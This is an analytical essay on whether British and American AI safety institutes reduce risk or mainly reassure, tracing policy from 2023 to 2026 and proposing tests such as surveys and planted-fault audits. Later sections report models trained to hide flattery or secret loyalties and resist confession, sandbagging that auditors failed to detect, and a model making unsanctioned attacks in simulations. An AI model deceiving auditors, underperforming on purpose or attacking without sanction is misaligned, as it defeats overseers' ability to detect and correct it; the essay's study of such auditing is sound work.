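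The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Either reason could explain the delay even if AISI had reassured no one.

Some legislators kept asking the government to give its AI principles legal force. One peer did so in a debate on 4 June 2026, quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

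### Narayan and the factory inspectors

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Pressure for an AI law grew that autumn, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety and AI agents from American developers reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for immediate action. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, described the existing law as patchy and confused, with many regulators responsible for some of the harms and nobody coordinating them.

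Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

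This was weak reassurance. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training itself. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain would also do little to protect the British from a system built in California. Narayan's excuse for not legislating relied on copyright and not on AISI.

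AISI featured much more in a speech he gave on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but the state had no means to enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with just four inspectors. Narayan argued that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws, and he praised AISI's more than a hundred technical experts. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

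The comparison with factory inspectors works better as an argument for a law. Parliament created the inspectors in the Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours and gave the inspectors power to enter mills. Britain already had factory rules before the act, but no inspectors. AISI is somewhat like an inspectorate, but it has no rules to enforce and needs AI companies' permission to examine their systems.

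### The clause in the cyber security bill

A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government moved indirectly towards binding powers by tabling an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill, already going through Parliament, was meant to toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

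Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith is hostile to the clause and may have chosen the broadest interpretation, but fairly objects that the government introduced it so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

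If Smith is roughly right about the powers, the clause is the closest Britain came to a binding measure on frontier AI in these three years. It also fits badly with the idea that ministers wanted to look active without doing anything, because a government seeking credit for a symbolic policy would be unlikely to quietly add a strong power to a technical bill at the last moment. But the power binds nobody until ministers write the regulations it depends on, and the bill was still not law at the end of November.

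### Ten gaps

On 13 October, the Commons business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Current staff from four developers then answered questions, followed by AISI and government officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it would use this evidence to judge the protections proposed in the cyber security bill.

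The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, five weeks later. It called AISI's work invaluable but stated that "AISI is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, grouped here by the four steps that must succeed before a test prevents harm.

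| Step | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| **Access** | No legal power to obtain models; no compulsory reporting of incidents; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| **Detection** | No independent verification of companies' safety claims; no required evidence of safety before release |
| **Action** | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds; no power to restrict or halt deployment; poor routes to liability and redress |
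| **Prevention** | Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

Most of these gaps concern what the law requires of developers, so better testing would not close them. The committee wanted targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argued that elected politicians, rather than technical staff, should decide which risks society accepts. AISI's scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

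The report is some evidence against crowding out. These MPs knew AISI well, admired it and questioned its staff, and still asked for binding rules. They even used AISI's weaknesses to argue for a law, because the institute's existence let them show exactly where voluntary testing falls short. The evidence is only modest, since a select committee can only recommend a law and backbench MPs follow the subject far more closely than voters do.

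### Burnham's principles

The government did not take up the call for a dedicated AI law. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, it stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The government set no timetable for a bill.

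Burnham proposed four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good. He hoped to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might need some safeguards sooner.

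AISI was directly involved in this, since the warning letter that Burnham read out to the MPs came from the institute. He had it published the same afternoon. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham credits Sunak with founding the institute and names AISI as one of the reasons for his announcement. The letter is the closest British parallel to the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Burnham also told the MPs that he wasn't trying to alarm anyone, though it is hard to read out such a letter without alarming people.

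So AISI probably helped to raise the political importance of AI, but the immediate result was a set of principles. The political journalist Shehab Khan complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws." The Budget did provide another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The document doesn't break down the sum, so AISI's share is unclear.

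An international agreement has advantages over a national law, because Britain cannot regulate a model that stays in America or China. But it gives other governments a veto. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China.

### When access becomes a reason not to legislate

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty at all. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

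Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator. This is the clearest sign that AISI has held back a binding measure, though not by reassuring the public. AISI's work depends on developers' goodwill, so the government has more to lose by regulating them when AISI's voluntary testing is better.

Whether the fear justifies waiting depends on how likely developers are to withdraw. In an invented example, AISI prevents 5 expected deaths a year with voluntary access, and a legal duty to submit models for testing would prevent 10 more if developers complied. If they pulled out of Britain instead, AISI would lose its 5. With *q* as the chance that they pull out:

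expected gain from the duty = 10 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q*

The duty is worth having if *q* is below two-thirds. If losing the models also left British hospitals and banks less able to defend themselves, and 15 more people died as a result, the duty would be worth having only if *q* were below one-third. Reynolds gave no estimate of *q*.

The available evidence suggests that companies rarely leave a rich market over regulation. Smith cites research in which the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU figure is only 4 percentage points higher despite the EU's stricter law, and Britain's 7% arose without any frontier AI law. However, these figures concern public releases. A company might keep selling in Britain while refusing AISI the early and generous access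 it now gives voluntarily. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would work on a company that wanted British customers if the law required early access.

By December 2026 the government had changed its official reason for waiting to legislate. Sunak had said that the government did not know enough to write a law. Three years later it had one of the best testing teams in the world, and Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law. Both arguments may have been sincere, but AISI's growing knowledge did not bring a bill closer in the way Sunak's argument implied.

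### America starts with a duty and loses it

Unlike Britain, the United States started with a reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not let anyone block a release. The American institute opened days later to accompany the requirement.

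In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over serious failures. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement, he added that it was important for testing to happen nationally.

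Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later. In his veto message, he mentioned that the federal institute was developing guidance on national security risks. He also argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. He thus rejected a binding measure partly because it might falsely reassure people, while pointing to a federal body with no binding powers.

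This is the best American evidence of an institute hindering a law, but it is not very strong, because much of the technology industry and several prominent Democrats had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. A year later he signed the milder transparency act that California has now. If the institute contributed to the veto, it only helped delay and weaken a state law.

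President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This ended the reporting requirement, but the institute survived and became CAISI that June. In effect, voluntary testing had replaced compulsory reporting. The institute is unlikely to have caused this, since the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order.

### Executive Order 14409

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with three more developers. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days and bars federal agencies from imposing mandatory licensing. Congress could still create a licensing system.

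Critics described the order as performative reassurance, and they have a good case based on its text. A company could decline the review, and one that took part could release its model whatever the reviewers found. Signing the order gave the public an impression of control that its provisions didn't support.

Yet the government was exercising control that same month by other means. The table sets the measures of 2026 side by side.

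| Measure | How the public learned of it | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing agreements (May)** | The government announced them | Voluntary |
| **Executive Order 14409 (June)** | The government published it | Voluntary |
| **Export control order (June)** | Anthropic's models went offline | Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable |
| **Request to restrict GPT-5.6 (June)** | Press reports | OpenAI complied |
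| **Testing framework (August)** | Press reports; the text is unpublished | Outsiders can't tell |
| **Request to keep new models from AISI (September)** | Press reports | AISI lost access for a time |

The measures the government publicised were not binding. The public learned mostly from journalists about the measures that changed what companies released. This pattern resembles Murray Edelman's account of symbolic politics.

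But this pattern fits poorly with the view that American oversight exists mainly to reassure. A government with that aim would have publicized its most impressive work by publishing the August framework and letting CAISI describe the dangerous flaws it was finding. Doing so would have taken little effort, but the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June.

Reducing risk doesn't explain all of this either. CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the June restrictions, and keeping models from Britain's testers made it less likely that someone would find a flaw. The simplest explanation is a third aim, giving the White House control over a strategically valuable technology. That control could lower the risk of a disaster, for example by keeping a dangerous cyber model away from criminals. It could equally be used to favour American companies or settle a dispute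 between advisers, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

Secrecy also affects the demand for a law. British campaigners and MPs could quote the warning in AISI's letter. CAISI can't publish, so it can't issue such a warning, however worrying its results, and it can do little to reassure the public either. Reports that its staff informally answered to a White House office suggest that its private warnings would go to the people who decide what the public hears.

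### Trading cooperation for relief from state laws

With no federal law, the states have become the main source of binding AI rules in America, and developers have tried to trade cooperation with federal testers for relief from those rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That August it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI.

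Such a deal would make crowding out a formal rule, because a company that signed up to the weak measure would be legally exempt from the strong one.

The case for the deal is that 50 different state laws are expensive to follow, and that state governments are badly placed to test for national security threats. Companies might also cooperate more reliably with CAISI than they do now if walking away meant losing their exemption.

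But the federal government already gets most of this cooperation without giving anything in return. Suppose that CAISI's testing prevents 6 expected deaths a year under the present agreements and would prevent 7 under the deal, and that state laws prevent another 4. The developers could truthfully advertise a scheme that prevents 7 deaths a year. But the deal would prevent only 1 more death through testing and would give up the state laws that prevent 4, so expected deaths would rise by 3 a year. To be worthwhile on safety grounds, the deal would have to give CAISI something it can't get today, such as the power to delay a release.

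Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Illinois still enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, a month after Executive Order 14409. The new federal review didn't stop the state from acting, but its legislators had probably made up their minds before the review existed.

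### Other explanations for the delay

Several other causes would have slowed legislation even if neither institute had existed.

The fight over California's SB 1047 is a clear example of industry lobbying. The industry's position in Britain is less clear. Burnham said that some people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed because even they were worried by the pace of development. Companies can sincerely want safety rules in general and still oppose each specific proposal.

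Politicians openly give competition with China as a reason for delay. Reynolds said that much of the AI race was about great power competition between the United States and China. The argument is stronger in Washington than in London, because a strict American law could slow the leading companies, and Britain has none of them. Britain's difficulty is jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged when it noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models and that Chinese open models are hard to control once released.

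Pressure from Washington explains much of the British delay, including the postponement in early 2025 and the caution after AISI lost access in September 2026. It can't explain why Congress passed nothing.

In 2023, limited expertise was a good reason to delay legislation. That reason is weaker now that AISI has built up expertise, but knowing how to break a model's safeguards isn't enough to decide what a law should require. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

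Britain has also had three prime ministers since AISI opened, each with other priorities, and a bill can fail through neglect without anyone deciding to drop it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's early priorities as the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, and describes how he scattered responsibility for technology across the government. According to Khan, Burnham said that he had needed persuading even to have a cabinet minister for AI.

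These causes overlap, and a list of dates can't separate them. There is also no Britain without AISI to compare with the real one. The absence of a law is very weak evidence that AISI made one less likely. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AISI left a bill's chance of passing by now at 30% or halved it to 15%. The chance of no bill passing would be 70% in the first case and 85% in the second. Since no bill has passed, that person should now put the probability that AISI halved the chance at 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.70), or about 55%, up from 50%.

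The polls are more informative. They show that large majorities of British voters want an independent regulator and doubt that the government puts their safety first, which suggests that AISI did not delay a law by making people feel safe. Voters might have been even more worried without AISI, but the government had plenty of public support for a law. It was ministers and officials who valued voluntary testing too much to put it at risk.

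## How to test which function dominates

The British and American record fits several explanations, partly because nobody wrote down in advance what would count against each one. Researchers can better distinguish between these explanations if they fix their predictions before collecting data.

Researchers also need separate tests for the public's reactions, politicians' motives and the institution's effects. They can't tell from a survey whether a laboratory finds dangerous flaws, or from the laboratory's success rate why anyone voted to fund it.

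### What each hypothesis predicts

The risk reduction hypothesis is that an AI safety institution makes harm less likely, and that people and politicians support it mainly for that reason. The reassurance hypothesis is that they support it mainly because it makes people feel safer, and would still support it even if it had no effect on harm.

| | If risk reduction dominates | If reassurance dominates |
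|---|---|---|
| **Public support** | Depends on whether the institution works, even if few people see what it does | Depends on whether people see it, even if it changes nothing |
| **Worry** | Falls when people learn that a danger has shrunk, and rises after a credible warning | Falls when the institution opens or appears in the news, whatever it has found |
| **Budgets** | Follow the hazard, and pay for better tests and for checking that developers fix flaws | Follow public attention, and pay for things outsiders can count |
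| **Legal powers** | Grow when voluntary access fails or developers ignore findings | Stay weak even after such failures |
| **Response to bad news** | The government publishes it and strengthens the institution | The government delays it, plays it down or reorganises the institution |

Some of these predictions distinguish the two functions better than others. A growing budget is consistent with both, so researchers would have to look at how the money is spent. Spending an extra £10 million on rechecking old flaws would suggest that an institution reduces risk, while spending it on an international summit would suggest that it mainly reassures.

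Some results will fit neither hypothesis. For example, the White House's unpublicised restrictions on releases in 2026 suggest that it wanted control more than it wanted to protect or reassure people. Researchers should report such results as failures of both hypotheses instead of forcing them into one.

### What women would pay for an ultrasound scan

Economists usually value a medical test by the treatment decisions it improves. Berwick and Weinstein (1985), in *What do patients value?*, suspected that this leaves out much of what patients want. They asked 62 women with current or recent normal pregnancies what they would pay for the information in an ultrasound scan, and separated the information that could affect a decision from the rest.

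On average the women said they would pay $706. About 26% of the value, or roughly $184, came from information that had no bearing on any decision. Another 37% came from information that was useful to the woman but not to her doctor. A study that counted only medical decisions would have missed 44% of the value.

Not all of the $184 was for reassurance, because some women may have been curious or wanted to see the baby. The sample was also small, and nobody had to pay.

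People can value knowing much less in other settings. *Willingness to pay for diagnostic certainty* (1999) describes a survey of 25 patients and 23 health insurance executives about tests for stomach ulcers. In it, 84% of the patients and 43% of the executives would pay at least $1 for the information, and the median amount was under $50. This gap is a good reason not to infer what politicians want from what voters say.

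An AI test can lead a developer to fix a flaw, much as a medical scan can guide treatment, or it can produce results that nobody acts on. Researchers could ask people what they would pay for an institute that runs each kind of test, but few would admit to wanting a useless institute for comfort. A better method is to describe only one kind of institute to each group of people and compare what the groups would pay.

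### A survey that varies visibility and effectiveness

Each participant would read about one imaginary AI institute. Researchers would randomly assign the institute to be visible or hidden and, separately, effective or ineffective. This factorial design would let them measure the effect of each feature while the other stays the same.

The descriptions could be short:

- **Visible:** the institute announces every test, and its work is often on the news.
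- **Hidden:** the institute works in private, and most people have never heard of it.
- **Effective:** independent reviewers found that it has halved the chance of a serious accident.
- **Ineffective:** independent reviewers found that it has made no difference to the chance of a serious accident.

Participants would then say whether the government should fund the institute, how worried they are about AI, and whether they want a law that makes developers pass a safety test before release. Malhotra and colleagues provide a good model for the last question. Before asking whether the government should ban plastic containers, they gave one argument for a ban and one against, so that the question didn't push people towards yes.

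Suppose the survey produced these invented levels of support for funding the institute:

| | Ineffective | Effective | Gain from effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
| **Visible** | 48% | 68% | 20 points |
| **Gain from visibility** | 18 points | 16 points | |

The average effect of each feature is the mean of its two gains:

effect of visibility = (18 + 16) ÷ 2 = 17 points

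effect of effectiveness = (22 + 20) ÷ 2 = 21 points

Here, the reviewers' verdict moves support by 21 points, so people don't care only about appearances. They don't care only about protection either, because visibility adds 17 points.

The hidden institute that works has 52% support and the visible one that doesn't has 48%, a gap equal to the 4-point difference between the two effects. A minister who could fund only one would lose just 4 points of support by choosing the ineffective one, and might well gain votes in practice, because real voters rarely get to read an independent review.

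The comparison of 21 with 17 also depends on the wording. If the reviewers had found that the institute cut the chance of an accident by 5% instead of half, effectiveness would probably have a smaller effect, and visibility might matter more. Researchers should therefore test several sizes of risk reduction and report how large the reduction has to be before it matters more than visibility.

### Extra groups and the main confounder

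The four groups can't show whether visibility misleads people, because the reviewers tell everyone how well the institute works. Two more groups would get no information about results, with one reading about a visible institute and the other about a hidden one. If support for the visible institute came close to 68%, people would seem to assume that an institute they hear about works.

A seventh group would read nothing about any institute. This group would provide a baseline for worry, since even people who read about a "hidden" institute have heard of it. Suppose 70% of this group wanted a compulsory testing law, compared with 64% of those who read about the visible, effective institute and 65% of those who read about the visible, ineffective one. Reading about the ineffective institute would then have reduced support for a law almost as much as reading about the effective one, which would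 be strong evidence of unwarranted reassurance.

The main confounder is accountability, because someone may prefer a visible institute on the grounds that journalists and Parliament can check it and so make it protect people better in future. To separate this motive from a desire for comfort, researchers could add a version in which the institute works out of public view but a committee of MPs sees everything. If support rose to the level of the visible institute, people would seem to want scrutiny more than publicity.

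It would count against the reassurance hypothesis if visibility changed neither support nor worry once people knew how well the institute worked. If support for the hidden institute did not depend on its success, that would count against the risk reduction hypothesis.

Nobody seems to have run this survey for AI. The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether a regulation would work or whether anyone would notice it. A 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues comes closer. According to Biały and colleagues, it found that general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust or their support for a policy. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers better.

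A field experiment would be more realistic than a survey. Researchers could send news of a real AI institute's work to randomly chosen areas and measure worry there a month later. They could not give some areas an institute and withhold it from others, as Newark's police did with foot patrols.

### How many people the survey needs

The invented effects are large compared with those researchers have found for real policies. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined experiments that told some people how well a policy worked. Evidence that a policy worked raised support from 50% to the equivalent of 54%, across 35 comparisons with about 31,000 participants. Evidence that it failed lowered support to 44%.

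Reynolds and colleagues rated most of these experiments as having a high risk of bias. When they kept only the better ones, the effect of good news was about the same. The effect of bad news was no longer statistically significant, though only three experiments with about 1,200 people remained.

A survey about AI institutes should therefore be able to detect a difference of about 5 points. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

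people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% "power") of detecting a real difference. For support of 50% and 55%:

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Four groups of that size add up to 6,240 people. Detecting the average effect of visibility alone would take half as many, because it compares two groups with the other two. But the most informative comparisons are between single groups, such as the hidden institute that works and the visible one that doesn't. Detecting the 4-point gap between those two would take about 2,450 people in each group.

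Seven groups of 1,560 people would require nearly 11,000 participants, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. A similar design has worked for other policies. *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health* reports an experiment on about 5,200 people that independently varied the evidence of effectiveness, the type of policy and the behaviour it targeted. The evidence of effectiveness changed support by a similar amount for each type of policy, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, while the targeted behaviour explained about 4%.

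### What happens after bad news

Politicians would be even less willing than voters to tell a researcher that they wanted an institute for show. How they act after the institute warns about AI, or after it is found to have failed, is more revealing.

Researchers would list every embarrassing warning the institute has issued and record its funds, legal powers and publications for two years before and after each one. If all three grow after a warning, the reassurance hypothesis looks weak, because a government that mainly wanted to calm the public would not pay for more warnings. The risk reduction hypothesis looks weak if all three shrink. Most of the data are public, in budgets, statutes and dated lists of reports.

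The main confounder is that an accident frightens voters as well as ministers, so extra money may be a gesture to calm voters. Comparing the institute with similar public bodies controls for general changes in spending. If its budget rises 20% after a warning while other research agencies get 12% more, its relative gain is 8 percentage points. But the scare could still explain that gain. Powers and publication are better evidence than money because a minister who mainly wants to reassure voters has little reason to let the institute embarrass the government again.

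Governments can also stop a warning before anyone outside hears it, which leaves researchers with no event to count. To find these cases, researchers would need to ask former staff about reports that were never published.

Journalists from the *BMJ* and other publications ran a test of this kind on Europe's system for approving medical devices. They used a fake hip implant to show that a substandard product could get past notified bodies, the private firms that certify devices. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, promised to end this "worrying and completely unacceptable weakness". *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the number of notified bodies then fell from 75 to 58 over several years. A new European regulation required them to requalify under stricter requirements, and only 11 had done so by February 2020.

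That looks like a government response aimed at protection. But a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone broke at about the same time and could have led to the same reforms without the journalists.

New York City's responses to criticism of its AI oversight have been mixed. After the state Comptroller found that the hiring law was weakly enforced, the city agency promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to conduct interviews and see demonstrations of the hiring tools, according to DLA Piper. Watching a tool work would be better than reading an employer's summary. But by August 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations of a separate 2023 audit of AI, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools.

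Nobody has run the test systematically on AI safety institutes, and each has had only a few years to receive bad news. An informal look at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a mixed result. On 28 September 2026, four days after the press reported that the White House wanted new models kept from AISI's testers, the institute published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An institute that existed mainly to reassure would be unlikely to risk annoying a developer that week. The UK government has also put more money into AI testing and defence, but it has refused to make testing compulsory. In the United States, the halt to CAISI's publications counts against the risk reduction hypothesis, though the secrecy might have had a security purpose.

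### Comparing legislatures

The bad-news test covers one institution at a time. To learn whether institutes displace laws, researchers need to compare countries, which the staggered founding dates make easier. Britain and the United States opened institutes in November 2023, Japan in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea in November 2024.

An event study uses those dates to estimate how legislative activity changes before and after an institute opens. The outcome could be the number of bills that would bind AI developers, with extra weight for those that pass a vote:

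bills in a country in a given quarter = country's usual level + worldwide level that quarter + effect of the institute *k* quarters after it opened + chance

The first term controls for parliaments that always produce many bills, and the second controls for events that affect everyone, such as the release of an alarming model. The remaining change is the one associated with having an institute.

Suppose a country has two such bills in the year before its institute opens and five in the year after. A similar country without an institute goes from two to six over the same period. The increase is three bills with the institute and four without, so the institute's estimated effect is −1. Comparing only the first country before and after would have suggested +3.

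The main confounder is alarm about AI, which leads governments to open institutes and legislators to write bills. South Korea's parliament passed its main AI law in December 2024, a month after the country's institute opened. But members had been working on AI bills for years, so the institute can't be credited with the law.

Researchers can partly check for confounding by estimating each institute's "effect" in the quarters before it opened, which should be close to zero. If the number of bills was already growing faster in countries that were about to open an institute, something else was probably driving both the bills and the opening. The comparison group should include only countries that had no institute yet, because a country that opened one a year earlier may still be adjusting to it.

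A clear fall in binding bills relative to the comparison countries would suggest crowding out and count in favour of the reassurance hypothesis, while a rise would count against it. But a fall would not refute the risk reduction hypothesis, because legislators might reasonably see less need for a law if the institute had made AI safer. This is one reason to test an institute's effects separately.

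There seems to be no published event study of AI institutes. The first one will probably be imprecise because only about a dozen countries have a comparable institute, most of them opened within 15 months of each other, and European Union members share a single AI Act. Someone would also have to read hundreds of bills and decide which are binding, ideally without knowing when each country's institute opened.

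### Repeating an institution's checks

An independent team can check whether an institution catches what it should by repeating a random sample of its tests without seeing the institution's results, like the engineers who back-checked Gujarat's pollution auditors. The team would need the same model versions and level of access as the institution had.

New York City's reviews of hiring audits did badly when the state Comptroller re-checked them. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, while the city had found one. If all of these were real, the city's finding was at most about 6% of the total. The study by Gerchick and colleagues also re-checked audits, but it used published audit reports, which can't show how a hiring tool treats real applicants.

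For frontier models, the main confounder would be how much each team spends on testing. AISI has shown that agents do better on hard tasks when testers pay for more computing power, so a second team with a larger budget might find more flaws without being more competent. Both teams should therefore get the same budget.

Two teams can also estimate how many flaws neither has found, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the institute finds 20 flaws, the second team finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the institute's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, the total is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. The two teams together found 29, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

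This assumes the teams search independently. If they use the same methods, they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and the true total will be higher than 50. No public body seems to have had a second team repeat its tests of frontier models in this way.

### Planting faults

Researchers can also avoid that problem by hiding faults themselves for the institution to find. The share it finds is a direct estimate of its chance of detecting a fault.

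Houston's crime laboratory has tested its analysts with invented cases since 2015. A separate division of the laboratory mixes these cases in with real ones, as *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes. Staff prepare blood with a known alcohol level, use police packaging and made-up suspects, and file volunteers' fingerprints under false names. Of the 973 planted samples submitted up to 2018, analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

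Disguising a test matters because people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 national study, American laboratories missed more real matches and reported more false ones on disguised samples than on announced ones. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that scholars have criticised announced tests as too easy.

AI researchers have begun to plant faults too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

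The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another AI to write a wide range of prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the auditor, because it used them too little or couldn't pick out the evidence that mattered. An institute's list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what the institute will catch.

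The AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise on its own staff in 2025 and found that its methods could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed (*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*).

The main confounder in such tests is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor's success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time against models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less against models that had learned it from examples, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults more like those that arise by accident.

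Every model in AuditBench also had a planted fault, so the results can't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. A better test would include some models without faults. An institute that flagged everything would find every planted fault, but developers would soon ignore its warnings.

These exercises tested methods, and the people or programs involved had advance notice that there might be something to find. Nobody seems to have run an end-to-end blind test of a public AI safety institution. Over several years, a developer could give an institute 50 versions of a model with planted faults, mixed with ordinary ones, without telling the testers or the staff who receive their reports.

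Suppose the testers find 30 of the 50 faults, and the developer acts on 12. The detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 points, but only 24% of the faults lead to action. If the developer's own team would have caught 8 of those 12 anyway, the institute deserves credit for 4, or 8% of all 50 faults.

A figure near zero would count strongly against the risk reduction hypothesis for that kind of fault, however many models the institute had tested, while a high figure would refute the claim that the institute is only for show. The test can't measure the last step, whether a fix prevents harm, because it involves no real attacker. The test would also require a few senior people at the developer and the institute to keep a secret from their colleagues for years, as Houston's quality division does.
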